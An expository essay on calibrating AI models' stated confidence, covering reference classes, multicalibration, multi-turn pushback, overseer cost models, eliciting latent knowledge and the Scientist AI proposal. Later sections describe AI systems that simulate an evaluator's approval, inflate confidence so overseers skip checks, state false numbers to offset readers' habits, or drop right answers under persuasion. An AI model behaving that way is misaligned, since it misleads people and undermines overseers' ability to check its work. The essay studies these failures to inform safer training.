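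The training starts from Llama 2 7B and has two stages.

1. The base model writes several paragraphs on the same topic. A stronger model merges them into one paragraph and attaches a confidence to each claim according to how many of the originals contain it. Llama then learns to imitate these summaries.
2. The model writes a new paragraph, and a simulated reader answers a related trivia question from it. One network lists the answers that the paragraph suggests, and another gives each of them a probability. The reward is the logarithm of the probability that the reader gives to the correct answer.

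The first stage teaches the model to base its stated confidence on how often its answers agree, so it would state a misprint it always repeats with near-certainty. Only the second stage uses an answer key. Its reward also penalizes reader probabilities that don't add up to 1 and straying from the first-stage model, which makes it harder to exploit quirks of the simulated reader. The logarithmic score is strictly proper, so it rewards informative paragraphs as well as calibrated ones.

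The table shows results for people who read the paragraphs and used them to answer trivia questions. The comparison model was trained with rewards for correct content only.

| Training | Readers' accuracy | Readers' ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Correct content only | 59.6% | 0.404 |
| First stage | 57.4% | 0.163 |
| Both stages | 60.1% | 0.116 |

The calibration error of 0.404 equals the readers' error rate, so they must have been practically certain of every answer they took from the comparison model. Both stages together removed most of this calibration error without reducing accuracy. With a language model as the reader, ECE was 0.213 on science exam questions and 0.342 on biomedical ones. Both are much lower than the comparison model's 0.439 and 0.620, but too high for a doctor to rely on.

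The human test is easier than it sounds, because the instructions told readers to ignore what they already knew and many of the confidence statements were plain percentages. Much of the reader's work was copying a number. The experiment shows that a model can learn to write numbers that stay calibrated when readers use them. It provides little evidence about words like "probably" or about readers with opinions of their own, and Band and colleagues leave ambiguous words and particular groups of users to later work.

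### Hedges as distributions

The later paper *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) addresses the ambiguity of hedging words by choosing them based on a meta-analysis of how people read 35 common expressions. Each hedge is meant to convey how often the model's samples agree, so listeners' interpretations determine the wording but not what the confidence is calibrated against.

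An average reading also hides how much readers differ. Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, therefore describe the confidence that a statement conveys by a Beta distribution, a curve over the values from 0 to 1 whose shape depends on two parameters, α and β. The mean, α / (α + β), is the average probability that readers perceive, and the concentration, α + β, shows how closely they agree. With α = 14 and β = 6, the mean is 70% and most readers perceive a probability between 60% and 80%. With α = 1.4 and β = 0.6, the mean is still 70%, but the probabilities readers perceive are spread over almost the whole scale.

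To change an answer's wording, the method estimates a distribution for the answer, for example from how 20 sampled answers group by meaning. It then shifts the mean to fit the observed share of right answers, without changing the concentration, and looks up hedges with a similar distribution in a prepared list. Finally, a language model rewrites the answer with one or more of those hedges. When the estimate came from sampled answers, this reduced a version of ECE by 45% to 59% on three sets of questions. When the correction came from a different set, the error fell by 30% to 62%.

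Yeh and colleagues also propose a score for single answers, Faithfulness Divergence. (Despite the name, it compares the wording with the truth and not with the model's own uncertainty.) It treats the perceived distribution as a prior, updates it by adding 1 to α if the claim is true or to β if it is false, and measures the change:

FD = (α + β) × KL(updated distribution ‖ original distribution)

KL is a standard measure of how far one distribution lies from another. If the claim is false, the first 70% hedge above scores 1.12 and the second 0.81, so the penalty is larger when readers agree on the wrong impression. This is sensible for a measure of surprise, but the score makes a poor training target because it isn't a proper scoring rule. For claims that are true 80% of the time, with a concentration of 20, wording that readers hear as 80% averages 0.48, while wording they hear as 65% averages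 0.39, and lower is better. A model trained on this score would learn to sound too doubtful.

In the main experiments by Yeh and colleagues, three language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters rated the confidence of each text, and no people took part as readers. Models of about this size did worst when Petridis and colleagues tested language models on words and numbers. A 7-billion-parameter Mistral model did no better than chance in that test, and one of the three raters is a newer or similar version of it. Yeh and colleagues checked their raters against human annotations, so the ratings are not arbitrary, but the gains still need to be tested on people.

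### Is the assistant answerable for its readers?

The listener standard covers everything that affects the decision, including length, tone and sentence order if they change what people believe. None of the other standards covers these. This breadth also makes it hard to accept as a complete standard.

One objection to calibrating against what the listener understands is that it holds the assistant responsible for readers' mistakes. If someone reads "80%" and concludes "almost certainly", it seems odd to call the assistant miscalibrated. This objection is convincing when one careless reader makes the mistake, but much less so when most readers do, because a developer can measure a common misreading in advance. Kent didn't blame the State Department for misreading "serious possibility".

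Whether a reply is calibrated also depends on who reads it. Suppose events that an assistant calls "possible" happen 25% of the time, but half the readers take the word to mean 5% and the other half take it to mean 45%. The readers' average belief is correct, but each reader is off by 20 percentage points, so the reply is calibrated for neither group. A different word might suit one group and mislead the other.

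The most troubling consequence is that the standard can reward a false report. Suppose readers add 15 points to any stated percentage, and the assistant's claims are true 80% of the time. If it says "80%", readers believe 95%, and the average logarithmic reward is −0.64. If it says "65%", they believe 80%, and the reward rises to −0.50. Training of the kind that Band and colleagues propose would therefore push the assistant towards "65%" if its simulated reader shared this habit, and that would mislead a colleague who takes numbers literally. The assistant could also lower readers' confidence by leaving out good evidence, since shorter explanations have that effect, or raise it with a bad argument for a true claim.

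Developers would do better to train the stated number against the truth and test the listener's belief separately. If most readers of "80%" come away 95% sure, the developer can put the number first, cut padding or explain what the number means in practice, but shouldn't change the number. This makes readers' beliefs somewhat less accurate, but the statement means the same to everyone and anyone can check it.

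Yeh and colleagues prefer words to numbers partly because people struggle to reason with numerical probabilities, and Kent conceded that many readers take only a general impression from a text, however carefully the writer chose the odds. A reply can give both, as in "probably, about 75%", so that readers get a general impression from the word and can see from the number exactly what it means.

The basis of the number matters as much. Kent complained that "apparently" and "reportedly" let analysts imply a judgement without saying whose it was or what supported it, and he wanted every important estimate to be "unmistakably ours". For the bridge, an assistant could say it is about 80% sure, the year comes from a guidebook, and it has not seen any official record. Most readers would have no reason to move far from 80%. A local historian who knows about the misprint should end up far below it,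 but she can do so only if the assistant mentions the guidebook.

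## Which questions and which users to count

A stated confidence of 80% can be accurate on average and still mislead a reader who understands it perfectly, if her questions differ from those used to measure its accuracy. Suppose an assistant always says it is 80% sure, and 95% of its claims about common topics are true but only 65% of those about rare topics are. It is perfectly calibrated on an even mix of the two, but someone who asks only about rare topics gets a false answer 35% of the time, instead of the 20% she would expect.

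The average also depends on whether one counts questions or people. Suppose that ten heavy users each ask 90 questions about common topics, and 90 occasional users each ask ten about rare ones. If 95% of the answers about common topics are true and 65% of those about rare topics are, then 80% of the 1,800 answers are true. But nine in ten users get true answers only 65% of the time, and the average over users is 68%. Benchmarks usually give every question equal weight, so they can't show how errors are distributed among users.

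### The reference class problem

In *The Logic of Chance*, the nineteenth-century logician John Venn asked how likely a certain John Smith, a fifty-year-old Englishman with consumption, was to live to sixty-one. Smith belongs to both the class of fifty-year-old Englishmen and the class of people with consumption, which have different survival rates. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach later named this the problem of the reference class.

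Defining the class by everything known about a case doesn't work, as *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein, 2023) explains. An insurer can estimate the chance that a woman called Alice will die within a year by counting deaths among women of her age with her blood pressure. It could add her weight, job, marital status and vaccination history. Each addition may change the estimate, but it also shrinks the class, until too few people are left to count. For an assistant, the narrowest class for a question about one bridge's opening year contains only that question, and the answer to it is either right or wrong.

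Alan Hájek argued in *The Reference Class Problem Is Your Problem Too* (2007) that the problem affects every major interpretation of probability, including those that treat a probability as a degree of belief. He doubted that anyone would find a rule for picking the right class, and suggested taking conditional probabilities as basic. Smith then has a probability of surviving given that he is a fifty-year-old Englishman with tuberculosis, but no unconditional probability of surviving. On this view, "I'm 80% sure" is incomplete without the description of the question on which the 80% depends.

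### One score, many groups

In *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, Hu (2024) applies the reference class problem to risk scores, such as estimates of whether a person will commit a crime. Writers on algorithmic fairness often say that a score calibrated within each racial group "means the same thing" for every person scored. Hu replies that this would follow only if race were the right reference class for every person.

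In her example, everyone has a score of 8, which stands for a risk of 80%. The people fall into eight equal groups by race, age and sex. Emily is white, female and 20 years old.

| Class that includes Emily | Share with the predicted outcome |
|---|---|
| White people | 80% |
| People aged 20 | 80% |
| Women | 67.5% |
| White women aged 20 | 70% |

The scores are calibrated by race, by age, and within each combination of the two, but not by sex. Emily's score of 8 therefore means 80%, 67.5% or 70%, depending on which class she is placed in, and another fact about her might change the figure again.

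Hu also points out that only a perfect predictor, one that always states 0% or 100% and is always right, can be calibrated in every group. If an assistant states many claims at 80%, for example, the ones that turn out false form a group in which none are true. This matters less in practice than it seems, because nobody can tell in advance that a question belongs to such a group. Emily's case is more troubling, since anyone can see her age and sex beforehand.

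According to Hu, a method for finding the right class wouldn't make the "same meaning" idea work either, because anyone who had one could look up the frequency in that class and wouldn't need assurance that the scores were calibrated.

Hu's point about evidence also applies to assistants, although her concern is fairness between people and questions aren't owed fair treatment. A question about a medieval law, asked in Portuguese and answered with a date, belongs to the classes of legal questions, historical questions, questions in Portuguese and questions about dates. An assistant may be calibrated on the first two and badly overconfident on the others. The person who asked therefore can't infer from "calibrated on law" how likely an answer given with 80% confidence is to be correct. If the overconfidence is mostly in one language, fairness between people matters too, because speakers of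 that language get most of the unexpected errors.

### Calibration in a list of groups

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues proposed a partial remedy in 2018, multicalibration, which requires calibration in every group on a chosen list:

P(claim is true | confidence = p, question is in group g) = p, for every p and every g on the list

Detommaso, Bertran and colleagues (2024), in *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs*, applied multicalibration to language models. In their example, a system is overconfident about academic citations and underconfident about the capitals of US states, yet perfectly calibrated over the two combined. They group prompts by clustering similar ones or by having a language model answer yes-or-no questions about each prompt.

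The groups may overlap. *Multi-group Uncertainty Quantification for Long-form Text Generation* (2024) notes that separate groups are the trivial case, because one can split the data and calibrate each part by itself. With overlapping groups, a correction for medical questions also changes the scores of some long questions, and may leave the long questions miscalibrated. The standard method therefore works in rounds:

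1. Divide the marked answers into cells, each of which combines one group with one level of confidence.
2. Find the cell where the share of all answers, multiplied by the squared gap between confidence and accuracy, is largest.
3. Replace the confidence in that cell with the observed accuracy.
4. Repeat until every remaining gap is small enough.

Each correction lowers the Brier score by the quantity in step 2. In the opening example, changing 80% to 65% for the rare topics lowers it by 0.5 × 0.15², or about 0.011, and changing 80% to 95% for the common topics lowers it by the same amount.

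"Small enough" has a precise meaning that depends on the size of the group:

average squared gap in g ≤ α / (share of all questions that are in g)

If α is 0.001, the typical gap may be up to 4.5 points for a group with half of the questions and up to 32 points for a group with 1% of them. The tolerance is looser for small groups because they supply fewer cases, but this gives users with unusual questions the weakest guarantee.

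The main difficulty in checking calibration for many groups is getting enough marked answers. Estimating an accuracy near 80% with a standard error of 5 percentage points takes 64. Twenty groups and ten confidence levels make 200 cells, which would need 12,800 marked answers, or fewer if one answer counts in several groups. Every combination of 20 yes-or-no features makes over a million cells, which would need about 67 million marked answers even without separating the confidence levels. Detommaso and colleagues warn that cells with very few answers lead to inaccurate corrections. They reduce the problem by correcting all answers at or below a given confidence together, or all those at or above it.

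But a short list can miss errors that appear only in combinations. Suppose an assistant states 80% confidence in every claim covered by the table below, which shows how many are true. Each cell covers the same number of claims.

| | Short questions | Long questions |
|---|---|---|
| Common topics | 65% | 95% |
| Rare topics | 95% | 65% |

Every row and every column averages 80%, so the assistant is multicalibrated for short, long, common and rare questions, but its stated confidence is still off by 15 points on every question. *QA-Calibration of Language Model Confidence Scores* (2024), which calibrates within groups of questions and answers, acknowledges a related limit: what the guarantee means to a user depends largely on how finely the developer divides the groups.

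Hu replies to multicalibration that adding more groups may make predictions more accurate, but can't settle what a score means for one person as long as errors remain. That is correct, but most decisions don't require a score to have a settled meaning for one person. A patient who asks about a rare drug needs to know that the assistant's confidence is calibrated for questions about rare drugs, and perhaps for one or two other features that matter, but not for every group that includes her question.

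### What grouping has achieved

*Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* tested two ways of grouping Qwen3-8B's answers, by the topic of the question and by features of the reasoning that the model wrote before answering, such as whether it expressed uncertainty, revised an earlier claim or checked a step. A language model labelled these features. The method corrects a separate confidence score for each answer and does not change the answering model. The table gives Brier scores on questions not used to fit the corrections.

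| Correction | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | TriviaQA | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.233 | 0.359 | 0.294 | 0.382 |
| One for all questions | 0.137 | 0.184 | 0.209 | 0.148 |
| By topic | 0.127 | 0.163 | 0.185 | 0.114 |
| By features of the reasoning | 0.113 | 0.141 | 0.164 | 0.125 |
| By both | 0.112 | 0.139 | 0.163 | 0.109 |

Most of the improvement came from applying a single correction to all questions. Compared with that correction, grouping questions by topic lowered the score by 7% on MMLU and 23% on PopQA, with the other two sets in between. Adding the reasoning groups to the topics lowered it by a further 4.5% to 15%.

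Correcting confidence by topic can miss differences between answers on the same topic. In one case, 87 answers about computer security had confidence between 70% and 80% after the correction. Their average confidence was 76.1%, close to their accuracy of 74.7%. But in 34 of them the written reasoning included several plausible answers, and only half of those 34 were right, compared with 90.6% of the other 53. The researchers presumably picked this case because it was striking, and the numbers are small, but a difference of 40 points is too large to explain by chance alone.

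Grouping by reasoning alone also improved calibration within topics, even though the method did not use topic labels. In all six MMLU topics the paper shows, the single correction left confidence too high for answers whose reasoning expressed uncertainty and too low for the rest. The improvement from grouping is encouraging because nobody can list every topic a user might raise. However, the method needs access to the written reasoning, and the experiments cover only one fairly small model.

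Adding a group can make the final scores worse. The paper gives a small example in which this happens because an early correction gives the same score to cases that the method should have kept apart.

### When two models disagree about a case

Two confidence scores can both fit the data on every group anyone has checked and still give very different numbers for the same claim, for example 90% and 60%. Roth and colleagues show that such a disagreement can't be both widespread and permanent if the two sides accept the same data.

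Their procedure collects the cases in which the first model's number is higher than the second's by more than some margin and measures how often the event happens in them, then does the same for the cases in which the second is higher. Suppose two scoring systems rate 1,000 answers, and on 200 of them the first says 90% and the second 60%. Someone marks those 200 answers and finds that 130, or 65%, are right. The first system is 25 points too high on this set, and the second is 5 points too low. Lowering the first system's numbers there by 25 points reduces its Brier score by 0.2 × 0.25², or 0.0125, and leaves the two systems 5 points apart on the set.

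Wherever the true share lies, at least one of the models must miss it by half the margin or more. Each round therefore improves one of them by at least a minimum amount, so the process must end, with the models agreeing to within a margin ε on all but a fraction α of the cases. The cases where the models disagree in effect serve as the reference class, so nobody has to choose one in advance.

The amount of data required grows roughly as 1 / (α³ε²), however complicated the models are. Reducing the share of unresolved cases from 10% to 1% therefore takes about 1,000 times as much data. Roth and colleagues discuss a man called Kasey, who is among the last 1% and gains nothing from the agreement about everybody else. They answer that there are few people like him, so an institution can have experts look at each case.

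They also stress that the procedure guarantees agreement but not truth. If it rains on half of all days, a forecaster who always says 50% may be describing real chance, or may be unable to tell wet days from dry ones in advance. We can't tell which from the record of rain. For language models, the more serious problem is a shared error. Two assistants that learned the same misprinted date will both give it with high confidence, and a procedure applied only where they disagree will never test it.

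### Choosing the class for a purpose

*A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (Höltgen, 2026) argues that the reference class problem "is not actually a problem". In this account, every probability is the output of a prediction method, which first describes the case, leaving out most facts, and then turns the description into a number. This is true even in gambling. The usual roulette odds ignore the motion of the ball, and in the 1960s Edward Thorp and Claude Shannon built a device that took more into account and predicted better. On this view, a single event has no true probability. Different methods are calibrated on different sets of cases, and a person should choose one she expects to be calibrated on the sets she cares about.

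Höltgen calls predictions calibrated on a set of cases if they add up to the number of events that occur in it. He proves that they also give the right total gain or loss if they are calibrated on each set of cases with the same stakes. Otherwise the total can be wrong, as the opening example shows. It has 1,000 claims stated at 80%, half common and half rare. Suppose a false common claim costs the user £1 and a false rare one costs £10.

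| | Predicted errors | Actual errors | Predicted cost | Actual cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common topics | 100 | 25 | £100 | £25 |
| Rare topics | 100 | 175 | £1,000 | £1,750 |
| All | 200 | 200 | £1,100 | £1,775 |

The confidence predicts the number of errors exactly and underestimates their cost by more than a third.

This account is harder to apply to single, grave decisions. Höltgen discusses Angelina Jolie, whose doctors estimated her risk of breast cancer at 87%, presumably from data on women with a particular genetic mutation. He thinks she could treat the 87% as her own risk, as long as she understood that it depended on the method used to estimate it. But he concedes that nobody can expect calibration over a handful of such decisions. A good record gives some reason to trust the next prediction, and he suggests judging the policy behind a decision instead of its outcome.

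This seems right about the philosophical puzzle, but Höltgen's advice assumes that the person who uses the prediction also chooses the method. An assistant's developer usually makes that choice, before knowing what a user will ask or how much a mistake would harm her. A user who cares only about rare topics knows which questions matter to her, but may have no way to find out how well the assistant answers them.

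### Claims that someone disputes

A reference class can also form after the assistant has answered. Suppose an assistant states 1,000 claims at 90%, and 900 of them are right. A user compares them with a second source, which disputes 90 of the 900 right claims and 80 of the 100 wrong ones. Of the 170 disputed claims, 90 are right, or 53%. Of the 830 undisputed claims, 810 are right, or 98%.

A user who looks at the assistant's confidence only when sources conflict will find that "90%" is right about half the time, even though the assistant was perfectly calibrated overall and its answers haven't changed. This is a selection effect, because errors are far more common among disputed claims. How much more common depends on who is disputing them.

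| Who disputes the claims | Right claims disputed (of 900) | Wrong claims disputed (of 100) | Share of disputed claims that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| A good second source | 90 | 80 | 53% |
| Someone who objects to half of everything | 450 | 50 | 90% |
| Someone who believes a common myth | 270 | 10 | 96% |

To be calibrated after seeing a user's objection, the assistant should lower its confidence to 53% with the first kind of user, keep it at 90% with the second, and raise it slightly with the third.

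Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep*, tested what models do when users push back. They define calibration separately for each turn of a conversation, so that of all replies given at turn t with confidence c, a share c should be right. In the experiment, a model answered a question and then received a message drawn at random from a set of persuasive messages meant to change its answer. The table shows the ECE of the models' stated confidence before and after the message. NQ is a set of questions from real web searches.

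| Model | TriviaQA | SciQ | NQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.22 → 0.42 | 0.15 → 0.32 | 0.42 → 0.51 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.44 → 0.58 | 0.20 → 0.35 | 0.34 → 0.46 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.26 → 0.31 | 0.15 → 0.20 | 0.48 → 0.47 |

Calibration got worse in eight of the nine comparisons. In a closer analysis of Llama, which measured confidence by token probabilities, the model changed right answers to wrong ones far more often than the reverse, and its confidence didn't fall to match. Averaging over turns can hide this worsening calibration. On TriviaQA, the expected calibration error of Llama's token-based confidence was 0.06 at the first turn and 0.26 at the second, but only 0.09 over all turns together.

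As a remedy, Zhang and colleagues trained a small network to estimate confidence from the model's activations. The training target was the accuracy of replies that came at the same turn and had similar confidence. On these three models and three sets of questions, the network's estimates had a second-turn ECE between 0.02 and 0.09.

However, the persuasive messages were random, like the objections of the user who objects to half of everything. Real objections often come from people who know something about the subject. A network trained only on random objections would probably learn to give real ones too little weight, which could leave an assistant overconfident with expert users. The right response to "Are you sure?" depends on how often users ask it about right answers and how often about wrong ones.

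### Test questions and real questions

A developer can learn about real use from a test only if its questions resemble the ones people ask. Höltgen gives a bound for the favourable case, in which the test questions are a random sample of real ones. If an assistant's average confidence over all real questions is 20 percentage points above its accuracy, at most about 10% of samples of 200 questions would show a gap below 5 points, and at most 0.4% of samples of 500 would. A random sample of a few hundred questions is therefore enough to reveal serious overconfidence.

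Test questions usually aren't representative of what users ask. People tend to ask an assistant about things they don't know and couldn't easily look up, whereas a test's author needs questions with an answer on record. If a developer knows the mix of real questions, she can reweight the test results by group to match it. For example, if users ask about rare topics 80% of the time, the accuracies from the opening example give an expected accuracy of 0.2 × 95% + 0.8 × 65% = 71%. This assumes that rare topics in the test are as hard as those in real use, which she can confirm only by checking answers from real use.

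Some tests deliberately select questions that models get wrong. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains 544 questions that are easy for people, such as counting the mugs at the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them. Each original question had to be simple, and at least one of five models had to get it wrong at least once in four tries. This is a sensible way to find weaknesses, but it means that accuracy on the exam probably underestimates accuracy on easy questions in general. An assistant whose confidence is right for everyday easy questions would therefore look overconfident on this exam.

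### The same question again

Humanity's First Exam, which Google researchers published in November 2026, also measures how consistently models answer correctly. Its questions come in families of four close variants. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When they had to succeed consistently, over repeated tries and across the variants in a family, their average fell to 86%, with a range from 80.5% to 92.4%.

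The exam doesn't measure models' stated confidence, but suppose an assistant said "97%" every time. That would be about right for someone who asks one of these questions once. It would be 11 points too high for a company that runs the same simple task in several versions and needs every result to be correct. The standard is still whether the answers are correct, but the company counts all the versions together as one case.

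The size of the drop depends on how errors cluster, as it does with the steps of an agent's run. A model that always failed the same 3% of families and never failed the others would show no drop. The best five models all scored 100% when one success in the repeated tries was enough, so their errors were occasional. A user couldn't avoid these errors just by learning which questions the model always gets wrong, though asking again would expose some of them.

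The kind of question still mattered. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less there than with text and symbols. The average figures are probably too high for someone who asks mostly about pictures and too low for someone who asks only about text.

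## What an overseer needs the number to mean

An overseer is a person or system that decides whether to accept, check or stop what an AI produces. Suppose a check costs 1 unit and a false claim that slips through costs 20. If a claim has a probability e of being false, accepting it unchecked costs 20 × e on average. The check is therefore worth its price when

20 × e > 1, that is, when e > 5%

The overseer should check every claim that is less than 95% likely to be true and accept the rest.

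Suppose an assistant would repeat a claim in 98% of its replies and says it is 98% sure. An overseer who takes the 98% as the chance that the claim is true expects to lose 0.02 × 20 = 0.4 by skipping the check, so she skips it. If claims like this one are right only 90% of the time, she loses 0.10 × 20 = 2 on average, twice the price of the check.

An error in stated confidence harms the overseer only if it crosses the 95% line and so changes whether she checks the claim. If an assistant says 70% about claims that are right 90% of the time, it is 20 points off, but she should check those claims anyway. If it says 98%, it is only 8 points off, but she skips the checks and loses an extra unit per claim. The 70% figure would still have the worse ECE. Overstated confidence can also do more damage than understated confidence, because a missing check can lose her up to 19 units, while a needless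 one wastes at most 1.

This rule assumes that a check finds every error. If it finds only a share d of them, checking is worthwhile when d × 20 × e > 1. With d at 50%, the overseer should check claims with more than a 10% chance of being false. With d at 5% or less, checking is never worthwhile, even for very doubtful claims, so she can only use a claim or discard it. If using a true claim gains her 5 units and using a false one loses her 20, she should use claims that are more than 80% likely to be true. She still needs to know how likely a claim is to be true, and no later check will catch her mistakes.

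### The standards compared

The table compares what a stated confidence might be expected to match.

| Stated confidence should match | Bears on whether to check? | Measurable without knowing the truth? | Holds for a single answer? | Can a model score well and still mislead? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The frequency of the answer in human text | Only where the texts are right | Yes | No | Yes, by repeating a common error |
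| The model's own repeated answers | Only where consistent answers are true | Yes | Yes | Yes, by repeating its own error |
| The share of true claims on a broad test | Partly | No | No | Yes, if its errors cluster in the overseer's cases |
| The share of true claims among cases the overseer relies on | Yes | No | No | Yes, but only through differences within those cases |
| The truth, judged by what the reader comes to believe | Yes | No | No | Yes, by giving a false number that offsets the reader's habits |

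An overseer can check a single answer against the truth standards only in the rare cases where the right probability is on record, as with the life tables. The standards that don't need an answer key leave out what determines the overseer's losses.

"Cases the overseer relies on" means claims she would accept without a check, grouped by features she can see beforehand, such as the topic or the kind of source. To save her work, the assistant's confidence must be calibrated on those cases and also discriminate between more and less reliable claims. Some claims must get more than 95% confidence and be right that often.

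### Truthful answers and honest answers

An overseer cannot check some claims, such as an AI's assurance that a long program has no subtle flaw. It would help if she could at least rely on the AI to say what it thinks. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) define this property in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* and ask whether training can guarantee it.

In their terms, an answer is truthful if it is true. It is honest if it is the answer that the AI itself considers most probable. For a question about some quantity Y, the answer y is honest if

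P_AI(Y = y | what the AI observes) ≥ P_AI(Y = z | what the AI observes), for every other possible answer z

where P_AI is the probability according to the AI's own model of the world.

A football referee can make an honest call that is false. Suppose his linesmen are right 99% of the time, and he follows one of their rare mistakes. Nobody in his position could have done better. Another referee wrongly believes that his linesmen take bribes, so he overrules a correct report. He is also honest, but he had the information and misjudged it. Friedl and colleagues prove that, in suitable environments, an AI makes neither kind of error if its observations determine the answer and it is capable enough, so its honest answers are exactly the true ones.

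This suggests that developers could train for honesty by rewarding true answers, but they would have to know which answers are true. In 2021, Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu described the problem of getting an AI to report what it knows even when its developers can't observe the facts. They called it eliciting latent knowledge, where "latent" means hidden from the people who ask.

### The weather reporter

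To illustrate the problem, Friedl and colleagues describe an AI that answers questions about the weather. The AI and its developers see the same reports of temperature, rainfall and wind speed, so the developers can check an answer about temperature against the reports. But no instrument records sunshine, so they can't check an answer about sunshine, although the AI may be able to infer it from the other measurements. The developers want the AI's best guess about both.

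Suppose the AI later learns that the wind gauge has jammed and always shows no wind. An honest AI would ignore the gauge and estimate the wind from the other readings. But if the people marking its answers still trusted the gauge, they would mark "no wind" as correct. The paper calls an AI an evaluation simulator if it gives whatever answer its evaluator would approve.

The paper proves two results about such an AI when it is "robustly capable", meaning that it chooses the best policy for its goal however the environment changes.

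- If the evaluator makes mistakes during training, and the mistakes follow a pattern that an AI can learn, then every robustly capable agent is an evaluation simulator. Anything else would earn less reward.
- If the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some in other circumstances, training may still produce an evaluation simulator instead of an honest agent.

Even perfect feedback on behaviour doesn't guarantee honesty. If the evaluator is always right, an honest agent and one that simulates the evaluation can give the same answers and earn the same reward. They differ only in cases outside the training data. If the training procedure doesn't otherwise favour one of two equally capable agents, the feedback won't favour the honest one.

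The theorem depends mostly on the condition about indifference. Real training algorithms probably favour some solutions over others that earn the same reward, and they might favour honest ones. The theorem shows only that the feedback can't exclude a bad result, not how likely one is. It also covers only training that depends on behaviour alone, so Friedl and colleagues suggest that developers could also base feedback on what they find inside the model.

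Other assumptions make the developers' task easier than it would be in practice, so a failure under them is more worrying. These assumptions are that the AI and its developers describe the world with the same variables, that every question refers clearly to one of those variables, and that the AI is never mistaken about its own observations. The result about learnable mistakes also requires that the AI's answer affect nothing except its reward, which is false when an overseer acts on the answer.

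### The evaluator's verdict as a target event

The theorems cover answers that state a single best guess, such as "the sun is shining", and not stated probabilities, but the same ambiguity arises for probabilities. A proper scoring rule rewards a model for stating the probability of whatever event the marks record. If an engineer marks a program as correct whenever she finds no fault in it, the model does best to state the probability that she will find none.

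When an assistant states 80% confidence in a claim, the number can mean an 80% chance that the claim is true or an 80% chance that an evaluator would call it true. During training, the two can be impossible to tell apart.

The paper gives the example of an AI that learns from an engineer's labels to judge whether code is correct. Suppose that every fault in the training programs was easy to see, so all her labels were right, and that the AI then judges 1,000 new programs.

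| Programs | Number | The engineer would approve | Actually correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | 850 | 850 | 850 |
| Visible fault | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Subtle fault | 100 | 100 | 0 |

An AI that predicts the engineer's verdict could state nearly 100% confidence in each of 950 programs. Measured against her verdicts, it would be almost perfectly calibrated. But only 850 of the 950, or 89%, are correct. Having her check all 950 would use 950 units and find none of the remaining faults, because she can't see them.

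Friedl and colleagues also distinguish scoring a forecast from training a model. A scoring rule gives a forecaster a reason to be honest when someone will score the forecast. In ordinary use, nobody scores most of an assistant's answers, so the overseer has to hope that a habit the model learned under scoring carries over to unscored questions.

### Scientist AI

One response is to stop rewarding approval altogether. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system called Scientist AI. Its central part, the Predictor, takes a statement and returns the probability that it is true. LawZero, the research organisation behind the proposal, gives an example in its introduction, *The Case for Scientist AI*, where the input is "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030" and the output is 0.05.

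The proposal first changes the training data. If a website gives 1931 as the year a bridge opened, the dataset records that the website made this claim on a particular date. The record is true even if the year is wrong. Only direct measurements, the outputs of completed computations, and proven statements enter the dataset as plain facts. In one of the paper's examples, the Flat Earth Society claims that the Earth constantly accelerates upwards. The dataset records that the society made this claim, and the Predictor assesses the claim itself as a hypothesis.

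Training then treats "the bridge opened in 1931" as a hidden variable that may help explain why people make the claim. The target is the probability of the statement given all the records, calculated by Bayes' rule. Suppose eight websites give 1931 and two old newspapers give 1932. Assume that only these two years are possible, that both are equally likely at the start, and that each independent source is right 90% of the time.

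| How the websites got the year | Odds of 1931 against 1932 | Probability of 1931 |
|---|---|---|
| Each found it independently | 9⁸ to 9², or 531,441 to 1 | Over 99.999% |
| All copied one guidebook | 9 to 9², or 1 to 9 | 10% |

A model that reproduced the frequencies in these ten sources would give 1931 a probability of 80% in both cases. The Predictor could do much better if it can infer from the records that the websites copied each other.

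Bengio and colleagues also require that training never reward an answer for its effects. Suppose an overseer checks any claim the assistant is less than 95% sure of, and a developer rewards the assistant each time she accepts its work without a check. For a claim that is 90% likely to be true, "90% sure" leads to a check and "96% sure" doesn't, so the reward trains the assistant to say 96%. LawZero gives the example of a footballer in Brazil's team who predicts that Brazil will lose and then makes his forecast come true by throwing the match.

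The paper's requirement, which it calls consequence-invariance, is that developers must not choose between versions of the Predictor based on what happens after release. They can still add those outcomes to the dataset for a later training run, as ordinary observations. The Predictor can forecast what its answers would cause, since that is a question about the world like any other, but training does not reward it for causing one outcome rather than another.

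The proposed system also has its own overseer. Before the system releases an answer, the Predictor estimates how much releasing it would raise the risk of certain harms, and the system withholds the answer if the increase is too large. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether a procedure would produce a deadly toxin. The Predictor gives the procedure a 55% chance of working, but it also estimates a 30% chance that releasing this figure would lead to harm, so the system withholds it.

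### What the proposal leaves open

Bengio and colleagues acknowledge several limits. They state what the relabelling of text must achieve but have no finished method for doing it. A direct measurement is easy to recognize in a laboratory file and much harder in a newspaper. They also assume that the Predictor will learn to assess plain statements of fact in subjects where the dataset contains few verified facts, which they leave for experiments to test.

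The guarantees are relative to the evidence. "Honest" here means that the answers follow from the data and the starting assumptions, and are calibrated and not strategic. With enough computation, the Predictor will almost never be highly confident where the evidence doesn't support it. But the evidence can be misleading. If the dataset in the bridge example contained only the guidebook and its copies, without the two newspapers, the correct calculation would give 1931 a probability of 90%. An overseer might be glad to see 90%, because it would at least lead her to check.

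The paper's main theorem bounds the probability that training produces a Predictor that would cause serious harm even with the safeguard in place. The argument is that such harm takes many coordinated underestimates of risk, that few possible Predictors make them, and that training doesn't reward them. The theorem doesn't cover harm from honest, uncoordinated mistakes, which are likely to cause most of the losses for someone who loses 20 units on each false claim.

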